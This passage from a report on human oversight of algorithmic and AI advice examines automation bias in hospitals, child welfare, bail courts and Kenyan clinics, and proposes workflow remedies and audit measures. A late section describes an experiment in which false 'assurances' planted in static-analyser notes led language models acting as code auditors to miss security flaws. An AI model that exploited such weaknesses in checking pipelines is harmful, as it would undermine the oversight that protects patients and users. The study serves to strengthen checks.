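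An operator can work out the same kind of range. Suppose consulting the independent source adds a loss of 1 in delay and effort. The source confirms 10% of wrong advice and contradicts 2% of right advice, so the average loss from holding is 1 + 10*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). This is less than the loss from accepting when *p* is above about 1.2%, and less than the loss from rejecting when *p* is below about 26%. She should therefore hold on unchecked advice, and on advice that only the partly shared source has confirmed, provided the next source is independent of both. The range narrows as the loss from delay and effort grows, and it disappears when that loss reaches about 4.2.

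Holding makes sense only if further checking could change the decision and will finish while the decision still matters. Commanders could have waited for a new image of the building in Minab, but a correct missile warning loses its value within minutes, so waiting has the same effect as rejecting it. A baby with low oxygen may come to harm while a clinician waits for a second opinion. An operator who holds should therefore set a deadline and decide beforehand what she will do if she has no answer by then. Without a deadline, a prescription on hold can be forgotten.

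Whether anyone can hold also depends on when the advice arrives. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes. Penda first considered running the review when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In tests, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to take them back. Penda moved the review to when a clinician finishes each part of the notes. It also had to coach clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

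Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician, Njeri, sought more information before deciding on treatment for an infant. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining him, and credits the tool with helping her find something she would have missed on any other day. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

### Costs without a common scale

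The figures of 100 and 5 make the arithmetic easy, but few organisations could defend such numbers. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many needless investigations of families are as bad as leaving one child in danger. The families and the child also suffer different harms.

An organisation can often avoid choosing exact figures by working out the ratio at which its decision would change. Accepting is the better choice as long as *A*/*R* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, this threshold is 19 for unchecked advice, about 29 after confirmation by the partly shared source and 186 after confirmation by the independent one. A manager who thinks a wrong acceptance is between 30 and 150 times as bad as a wrong rejection should therefore require independent confirmation, whatever the exact figure.

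Even a check this good is not enough for some decisions. If postponing a strike on one building does little harm and a mistake could kill more than 150 people, the ratio may well exceed 186. Commanders would then need further evidence, because even advice that the independent source confirmed would be too likely to be wrong. A law may also forbid the trade-off altogether, and an operator cannot use the formula to set that law aside.

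The rule needs an estimate of *p*, which may be as uncertain as the costs. In the example, the rule narrowly favours rejection if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but favours acceptance if it is wrong 4.5% of the time. Few organisations measure their error rates precisely enough to distinguish these rates. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the choice between accepting and rejecting matters little on average, and the operator gains more from checking the recommendation than from refining her figures.

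### Overridden drug alerts

With drug alerts, rejecting a correct alert is usually a worse mistake than accepting a wrong one, which may only mean the doctor has to choose another medicine. If it is 20 times as bad, she should follow an alert even when it is probably wrong, and override it only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 95%. Yet doctors in many hospitals override most alerts. Several studies have had reviewers judge whether those overrides were justified.

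*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers looked at eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and considered 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction.

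About two thirds of the overrides were right, but their overall value also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. These overrides were better than accepting all 496 alerts only if dismissing a justified alert was less than about 2.1 times as bad as heeding an unjustified one (338/158). That is hard to believe for interactions that can damage the heart. However, the prescribers in the sample were those who overrode the most, so their colleagues may have judged better.

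Reviewers in another hospital study found far fewer useful alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. The researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, and checked 382 alerts against patients' records. Only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382, and at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant. Counting only overrides would miss these cases, in which doctors may have changed a sound prescription for no benefit. The 7.3% does not describe all alerts, because the researchers chose medicines whose alerts they expected to be less relevant.

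There can also be too many alerts for anyone to weigh each one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Across all departments, staff overrode 95% of alerts, and gave no reason for 37.7%. Reviewers most often found overrides inappropriate when the alert concerned a drug allergy.

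That result conflicts with the penicillin alert studies described earlier, in which prescribers thought most of their overrides were appropriate. It also conflicts with *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a review of 11,350 serious alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, where staff were more likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts than to others. The quality of the allergy records may explain part of the disagreement. A doctor who overrides most allergy alerts may be right in most cases if many entries are out of date, but the same habit would be dangerous in a hospital with accurate records. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's figures to decide which alerts its staff may safely dismiss.

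### Child-welfare staff shown the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what trained staff do when a system in use gives wrong advice. Such evidence is rare, because nobody would deliberately mislead staff about children at risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed decisions by staff on the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect.

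From August 2016 the staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. The model estimated the chances that a child would later be removed from home and that someone would report the family again. If the score for removal was at least 18, the system labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault made some database queries return zero when the true value was higher, so the model calculated scores from incomplete histories. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen.

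Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but 57% of those wrongly given that label, so they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong. They still investigated the wrongly labelled cases more often than cases overall (about 45%). Some of these extra investigations may have been justified, because most of the errors in the scores were small and the call itself could give grounds for concern.

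Staff corrected more clearly for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. For scores that were too high, a similar pattern appeared only at the top of the scale.

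De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this to the information the staff had. The staff heard the calls and had access to the administrative records, which still contained the correct histories. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool was introduced, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Staff would also have agreed better with the corrected score than with the faulty one if they had ignored the displayed score and relied on the records. They did not ignore it altogether, because after the tool arrived they investigated more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones. But the comparison cannot show that they noticed an error in any particular score. Because it uses the corrected score as its standard, it also does not show that staff could improve on a properly working model.

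### Judges who depart from the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. The judges decide whom to release before trial, and by law may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. They receive risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they often override.

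A more lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with the estimated rate among the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some defendants like those stricter judges detained, and the researchers extrapolated from what those released defendants did. Without this step, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

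On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

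The two groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that court officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

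The comparison assumes that judges are trying to predict misconduct. If they have other aims, a poor result may not mean poor judgement. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the results are less likely to be explained by judges caring more about one type of misconduct than another.

Judges may still consider the consequences for themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that advice changes the consequences a judge expects. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if that person offends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When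 the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct changed little throughout, so public scrutiny affected how often judges overrode the algorithm without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

Studies in other fields also give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In a third study, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

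### Recorded responses in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's clinics provide some of the most complete records of how clinicians respond to a language model during real visits. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In the first version of AI Consult, the clinics' language model tool, the officers had to click a button to get advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians used that version of the tool. It made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, a total of 58%. Across all the visits, they changed their notes because of the tool in only 38%. They were not screening out the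 bad advice, although the reviewers had to infer from the notes what each clinician had adopted. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

A later version reviews every visit automatically and shows a red pop-up when it detects a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can leave the decision unchanged. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from April to July 2025 in which an expert panel assessed 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

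If acting on wrong advice is 20 times as bad as rejecting right advice, accepting is the better choice only when the error rate is below 4.8%. An error rate of 4.2% is low enough even then. In a clinic, ignoring a correct warning may be nearly as bad as following a wrong one, so a clinician who knew only the alert would do best to follow it. The clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel judged 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified.

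At least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have been partial acceptances, even if the panel faulted every refusal and every full acceptance. Outright refusals cannot account for most of the unjustified decisions. A clinician who adds a missing test but keeps an unsuitable antibiotic has accepted one part of the advice and overridden another, so an evaluator needs to judge each part separately.

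In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, which covered nearly 40,000 visits, Penda tried to raise acceptance of the tool's alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last alert was still red, and ran the tool invisibly for clinicians without access for comparison. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect. Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. After these changes, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the others.

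Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. This suggests that pressure to clear red alerts did not lead clinicians to accept more wrong advice. However, the physicians agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

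The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. A clinician was therefore right to take a red rating seriously, but could not treat a green one as proof that the treatment was sound.

Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, or one for roughly every 48 minutes of extra time. Clinicians also avoided other kinds of error in that time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the extra time per prevented error may be much lower.

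Decisions that looked better on paper did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. In the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because failures were rare in both groups, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. It is also unclear how many patients the overrides harmed, because the expert panel judged only the decisions.

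Clinicians' approval of advice is a poor substitute for a record of what they did with it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) measured acceptance using 4.5 months of clinicians' feedback on another language model, which was built into a health-record system. At Penda, clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight. In the first month, they also left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them.

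### When the operator knows something the system lacks

The child-welfare staff had correct records that the model had failed to read. The more accurate judges drew on information the algorithm did not use, and a doctor may know her patient has taken a drug safely for years. In each case, the person had a reason to override the system that it could not have taken into account.

Extra information doesn't justify an override by itself, because the less accurate judges had it too. It must be sufficiently more likely to reach the operator when the advice is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the independent source has confirmed a recommendation, leaving a 0.5% chance that it is wrong, and acting on wrong advice is 20 times as bad as rejecting right advice. A new fact then justifies an override only if it is more than about nine times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is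 right. If both mistakes are equally bad, it has to be about 186 times as likely.

By this test, a family history that the model has recorded as zero can be strong evidence against a low score. An out-of-state address is weak evidence against a recommendation to release, because it is not much more common among defendants who later miss court or commit an offence. The judges who reacted to a shocking case involving another defendant had new information, but it was almost no evidence about the defendant before them.

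An override is also easier to justify when the operator can point to a wrong or missing fact than when she weighs the same facts differently. Hotline staff, for example, could look up a child's past and find that the score rested on a false zero. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will return to court from incomplete clues, much as the algorithm does.

Penda's results seem harder to reconcile with this, because the clinicians could examine their patients and the tool had only their notes. Sometimes that advantage was real. The first version of the tool treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. But many alerts concerned information the clinician had not yet collected, such as vital signs. She could get this information by examining the patient, but she had no grounds to override the alert until she did.

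The panel may also have been too strict. If its members worked from the written notes, they could not know about anything the patient said or the clinician saw that was not recorded, so some sound overrides would have looked unjustified. Unrecorded information probably does not explain most of the 716 decisions, but nobody can tell how many it explains unless clinicians record the fact they based each override on.

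## Changing the workflow so that the check is made

Clinicians at Penda had to acknowledge a red alert, but could do so without taking the requested vital signs. An organisation that wants its staff to check recommendations can change what they see first, what the screen shows, who else has to look, or what the software lets them do. All of these changes take time, and several that sound sensible have had little effect in tests.

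*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls automation bias weak when an operator doesn't consult available evidence that contradicts the advice, and strong when she knows about that evidence and follows the advice anyway. Workflow changes are more likely to help with the weak kind.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who has to give her own answer first must look at the evidence before the system's answer can influence her. She can then compare the two answers, which makes a disagreement harder to overlook.

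Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 laypeople in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

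One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

| Third case, in which the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
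| Gave the AI's wrong answer at that step | 10 | 15 |
| Answered "medium" at that step | 32 | 35 |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's wrong rating. At least 17 of them then gave up a correct answer, and the remaining difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright, but many more settled on "medium", so counting only full acceptance would have missed most of the harm.

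The second experiment had 260 participants, clearer witness statements and nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three wrongly rated cases right.

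*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites this work as showing that people who see the AI's output first are more likely to align with its errors. That is true of the judgements they gave on their own, but the number who accepted a wrong rating differed little between the groups in either experiment.

A first answer is therefore most useful if the organisation keeps it and acts on it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. The third party would have many disagreements to settle. In the first experiment, 48 of the 74 people who judged first disagreed with the AI in at least one of the two cases it got right.

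### Making people stop before they accept

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong on a quarter of the questions.

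Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
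| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but participants who received them still did much worse on the same questions than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a button may work as well as a 30-second wait. With the wait, a doctor who gets 60 alerts a day would spend half an hour a day waiting.

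Forcing may also make people less willing to use correct suggestions. The figures in the table imply that, when the suggestion was correct, participants answered about 72% of questions correctly if they saw it immediately and about 67% with a forcing design. If these rough figures also held for a more accurate system, forcing would produce more correct answers only if the AI was wrong more than about 20% of the time. If errors caused by wrong advice were 20 times as harmful as other errors, forcing would be worthwhile once the AI was wrong more than about 1.3% of the time.

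Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. An organisation that chooses the design users say they prefer may therefore choose one with which they miss more errors.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found similar results in radiology. Participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Writing down an answer may make people defend it, so a workflow that starts with a person's own answer should not leave that person to decide whether a disagreement needs another look.

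Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people studied each problem before seeing the AI's suggestion. Having more time to study the problem encouraged them to trust their own judgement, while having less time to decide after seeing the suggestion increased its influence on them. A hospital that asks staff to give their own answer first, but doesn't allow extra time for it, could lose much of the benefit.

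### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Designers often add explanations to help users recognise mistakes, but they can also make users more willing to accept whatever the system recommends. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make decisions more accurate. In one study they review, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which highlight the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

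Changing the style of explanation has not solved the problem. In other studies from the review, complex explanations overloaded readers, while very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong advice. Offering explanations in several formats did not significantly improve people's ability to spot errors.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which an account of the system's reasoning may not do. The paper adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so better explanations can help only in some settings.

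If an AI draws its route through a maze, a person can easily check it by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) report five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. They conclude that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. This is the trade-off in the earlier rule that a lookup is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. A good explanation makes the check easier (a lower *c*) or more likely to reveal an error (a higher *d*).

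An explanation such as "The pharmacy list shows warfarin, last dispensed on 3 March" helps a doctor check a drug alert because she can ask the patient about it. A score such as "87% confident" gives her nothing to look up. The explanation comes from the same list as the alert, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows her which fact to check elsewhere.

An explanation can make an error easier to find, but people may still need a reason to stop and check. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which people could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. They still followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time when they saw the list immediately, compared with 48% when the same kind of explanation came with a forcing design.

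### Instructions and accountability

Telling people to check is the easiest remedy to apply. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of instruction in *Check the box!*, with 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students. Participants used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised.

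One group received a warning that such systems make errors. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for verifying the dashboard's assessment, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third received only basic information.

For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight for the group given basic information. For the second job, the clear increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, which did not contain the planted errors. The notice about responsibility did not significantly increase checking.

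Neither instruction improved the choice of applicants. All three groups picked more than four of the five best candidates on average, so there was little room for improvement. The warned group nevertheless rated their own decisions higher than the group with basic information did (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5). Across all three groups, participants who opened more of the pages that showed the errors chose better. A warning should therefore name the error to look for and say where it would appear, for example by telling recruiters to check foreign degree titles against the CV.

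Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice about responsibility may have failed because it concerned the decision itself rather than how participants reached it. They cite earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. The participants may also have expected the experimenters to judge them regardless of the instructions. Mosier's study of pilots fits the first explanation. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked more.

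An organisation can ask staff to explain how they reached a decision at the time they make it. A prompt such as "What dose did the patient say he takes?" requires them to talk to the patient, whereas "I accept responsibility for this decision" requires only a click. Questions like the first take longer to answer, so they are best suited to decisions where an error would do serious harm. Repeated warnings are a weak substitute, and letting staff experience real failures in training has a somewhat better record.

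### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed, but only if she checks independently. In Skitka's research, pairs of students followed wrong directives about as often as students working alone, and in Minab several offices approved a target without correcting its label. How much a second person helps depends largely on what she sees before she gives an opinion.

Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 20 get through. If a second reviewer also catches 60% of errors and works without seeing the first one's answers, and their mistakes are independent, only eight errors get past both. If the second reviewer instead sees that the first has approved the recommendations, and catches only a fifth of the remaining errors, she removes four and 16 get through.

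Separate reviews also create disagreements. In the example, the reviewers disagree about 61 recommendations, 24 of which are wrong, and somebody has to settle each disagreement. A hospital that cannot do separate reviews for every prescription could reserve them for drugs that can be fatal.

Ideally, the second reviewer receives the question and the evidence without the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. If both reviewers see the recommendation, it may mislead them both, even when the first reviewer's answer is hidden from the second. The second reviewer should also have a source that the first did not use.

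Many organisations require a second signature only for overrides. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. If an official changes its rating, someone else has to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra signature makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, though that may not be why officials disagree so rarely.

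Requiring approval for an override makes sense when a mistaken override is worse than mistakenly following the recommendation. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring report of child abuse uninvestigated. For a military strike, the rule should instead require a second signature before anyone acts on the recommendation.

### Record dates and expiry blocks

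Next to the recommendation, the screen should show when somebody last observed the fact and when the record expires, so that the operator can judge the record's age. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with outdated documents, language models did far better when they were told when the old advice had stopped applying than when they were given only dates. Nobody has shown that people respond the same way, but an expiry date at least spares them the calculation.

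Operators can overlook a visible date or, when in a hurry, dismiss a warning. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Jovchevski and colleagues propose building friction into decision systems with "defeaters". In philosophy, a defeater is a fact that removes the justification for a belief. An expired observation date can remove the justification for believing a target label. A block adds much more friction than a warning, because the action cannot proceed until someone has dealt with the doubt.

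The expiry limit should depend on how quickly each type of record becomes wrong and how much harm an error could do. If 3% of a set of records become wrong each year and the limit is one year, about 97 of every 100 records that reach the limit are still right. At five minutes per check, staff would spend nearly three hours to find each wrong record. That is little time to spend before a military strike, but a lot for a drug that might cause a mild rash. If the limit is too strict, staff will learn to treat lifting the block as a formality.

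The rules for lifting a block matter as much as the limit. A workable set would separate having new evidence from having none.

| Situation | Who may lift the block | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| A new observation confirms the record | The operator | The observation, its source and its date, which becomes the record's new date |
| A new observation contradicts the record | Nobody; the operator rejects or revises the recommendation | The correction, and confirmation that it reached whoever maintains the record |
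| No new observation, and the action can wait | Nobody; the operator holds | Who is seeking the observation, and by when |
| No new observation, and waiting could do serious harm | A named senior person who is not responsible for meeting the deadline | Her name, her reason, the time and the age of the record, which keeps its old date |

The last row is the easiest to abuse. If a commander under pressure to deliver targets can also waive the block, the block is no more than a warning that takes longer to dismiss. Each waiver should cover one decision, so that nobody can release a whole list with one signature. The old date must stay on the record because granting a waiver does not mean anyone has made a new observation.

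Hospitals need an exception for emergencies, since a patient with severe sepsis cannot wait while someone traces a penicillin allergy recorded in 1984. A doctor could lift the block herself and explain why afterwards. If staff use the exception often, either the limit is wrong or they are using it to save time.

Evidence for expiry blocks comes mainly from cases in which one might have helped. Central Command's stricter procedures for refreshing targets have a similar aim, but without published results they are weak evidence of how well blocks work.

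### A second AI as the checker

Software can check every recommendation, including those that people have no time to examine. Suppose staff can thoroughly check 100 of 1,000 recommendations and catch 90% of the errors in those they check. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, a random 100 will contain about five errors, and staff will catch four or five. If a second AI first screens all 1,000 and flags only 40% of the wrong ones, along with 5% of the right ones, staff will have about 68 to check and will catch 18 errors.

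The gain is large even though the second AI is mediocre. But it failed to flag 30 wrong recommendations, which now appear to have been checked and found correct. Staff should use their remaining 32 checks on a random sample of the recommendations it did not flag. They would find only about one more error, but over several months they would learn what kinds of error both systems miss.

Two AI systems are likely to miss the same errors if they use the same records or learned from similar data. If the second AI reads the same medication list as the first, it can catch faulty reasoning about the list but not a drug missing from it. Where possible, the second AI should use different data, and it should answer before seeing the first one's answer.

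Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, a manuscript submitted for publication, tested how language models respond to another program's findings. The models had to decide whether code contained a security flaw. The code came in pairs, with one version from before programmers fixed the flaw and one from after. Some runs included notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

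The researchers falsely stated in some notes that flawed code contained a safety check (a false assurance) and in others that repaired code lacked one (a false alarm). The models had the code and could have found either error by reading it.

One DeepSeek model recognised 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes about the relevant lines, but 64% when given false assurances about the same lines. False assurances also reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models tested later. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired code rose from 67% to 79%.

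Alarms seem to have prompted the models to check, and assurances to stop checking. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error when it checked.

Liu and Gao then tried to get the models to check the code. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the first set of code but by only eight on new code, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Having the model audit the code before seeing the notes also did little against false assurances. The best method was to verify each note in a separate request and then show the model which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances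 from 54% to 66%, without reducing it when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that could also have been chance.

Separate verification doubled the number of requests. When the DeepSeek model checked claims one at a time, it also wrongly refuted 45% of the analyser's true warnings. A checker with that error rate should not be able to delete warnings before a person sees them.

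The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and real tools may make errors that are harder to spot. The experiment also concerned code, where the model had the evidence in front of it. Even so, the same pattern appeared when Shah and colleagues gave models a faulty record of internet standards. The words "in force" stopped the models from using contrary evidence. Designers who link two AI systems should therefore take particular care to verify messages such as "no interaction found" or "target data current" separately before the second system relies on them.

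An organisation can also have the AI check the person's work, as Penda did. The clinician then has to write down her own findings before she gets advice on them, although she can still accept a wrong correction.

### Tests on professionals and on laypeople

Many of these remedies have been tried mainly on volunteers who had no experience of the task.

| Remedy | Evidence from professionals | Evidence from laypeople, students or models |
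|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Fogliato and colleagues, in radiology | Agudo and colleagues; Buçinca and colleagues |
| Waiting for the advice or asking to see it | None in these studies | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Explanations | Radiologists with heatmaps, in the review by Romeo and Conti | Vasconcelos and colleagues, with mazes |
| Accountability | Mosier's pilots | Kupfer and colleagues |
| A second person | Two-person flight crews, but no pilots flying alone for comparison | Skitka's pairs of students |
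| Record dates and expiry blocks | Cases such as Minab, but no experiment | Language models given expiry information |
| AI as a checker | Penda's clinicians, whose work the AI reviewed | Liu and Gao, with language models only |

Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing research in which laypeople and professionals responded similarly to risk scores in criminal justice. This similarity may not hold in other fields. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as well as inexperienced ones. A remedy that helps novices could therefore do less for experts, who make fewer of the errors it prevents.

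Professionals also have to work with a remedy for much longer than participants in an experiment do. The meal experiment took an average of 15 minutes, and the participants had nothing else to do. A nurse who has the same 30-second wait dozens of times a shift may use it to think about the patient, or she may start another task and accept the suggestion when she comes back.

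## Showing that the check works: audits, measures and legal duties

The easiest figure to collect about a check is how often staff accept the system's recommendations, but it is almost useless on its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those 50 has an acceptance rate of 95%. So does one who rejects 50 at random, but on average he accepts 47 or 48 of the wrong recommendations.

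Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit that found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone does not show whether officers caught all of the system's errors or almost none.

An audit should report both the share of wrong advice that operators reject and the share of right advice that they accept. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of an operator who follows an independent source.

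| Operator | Acceptance rate | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 5% | 95% |
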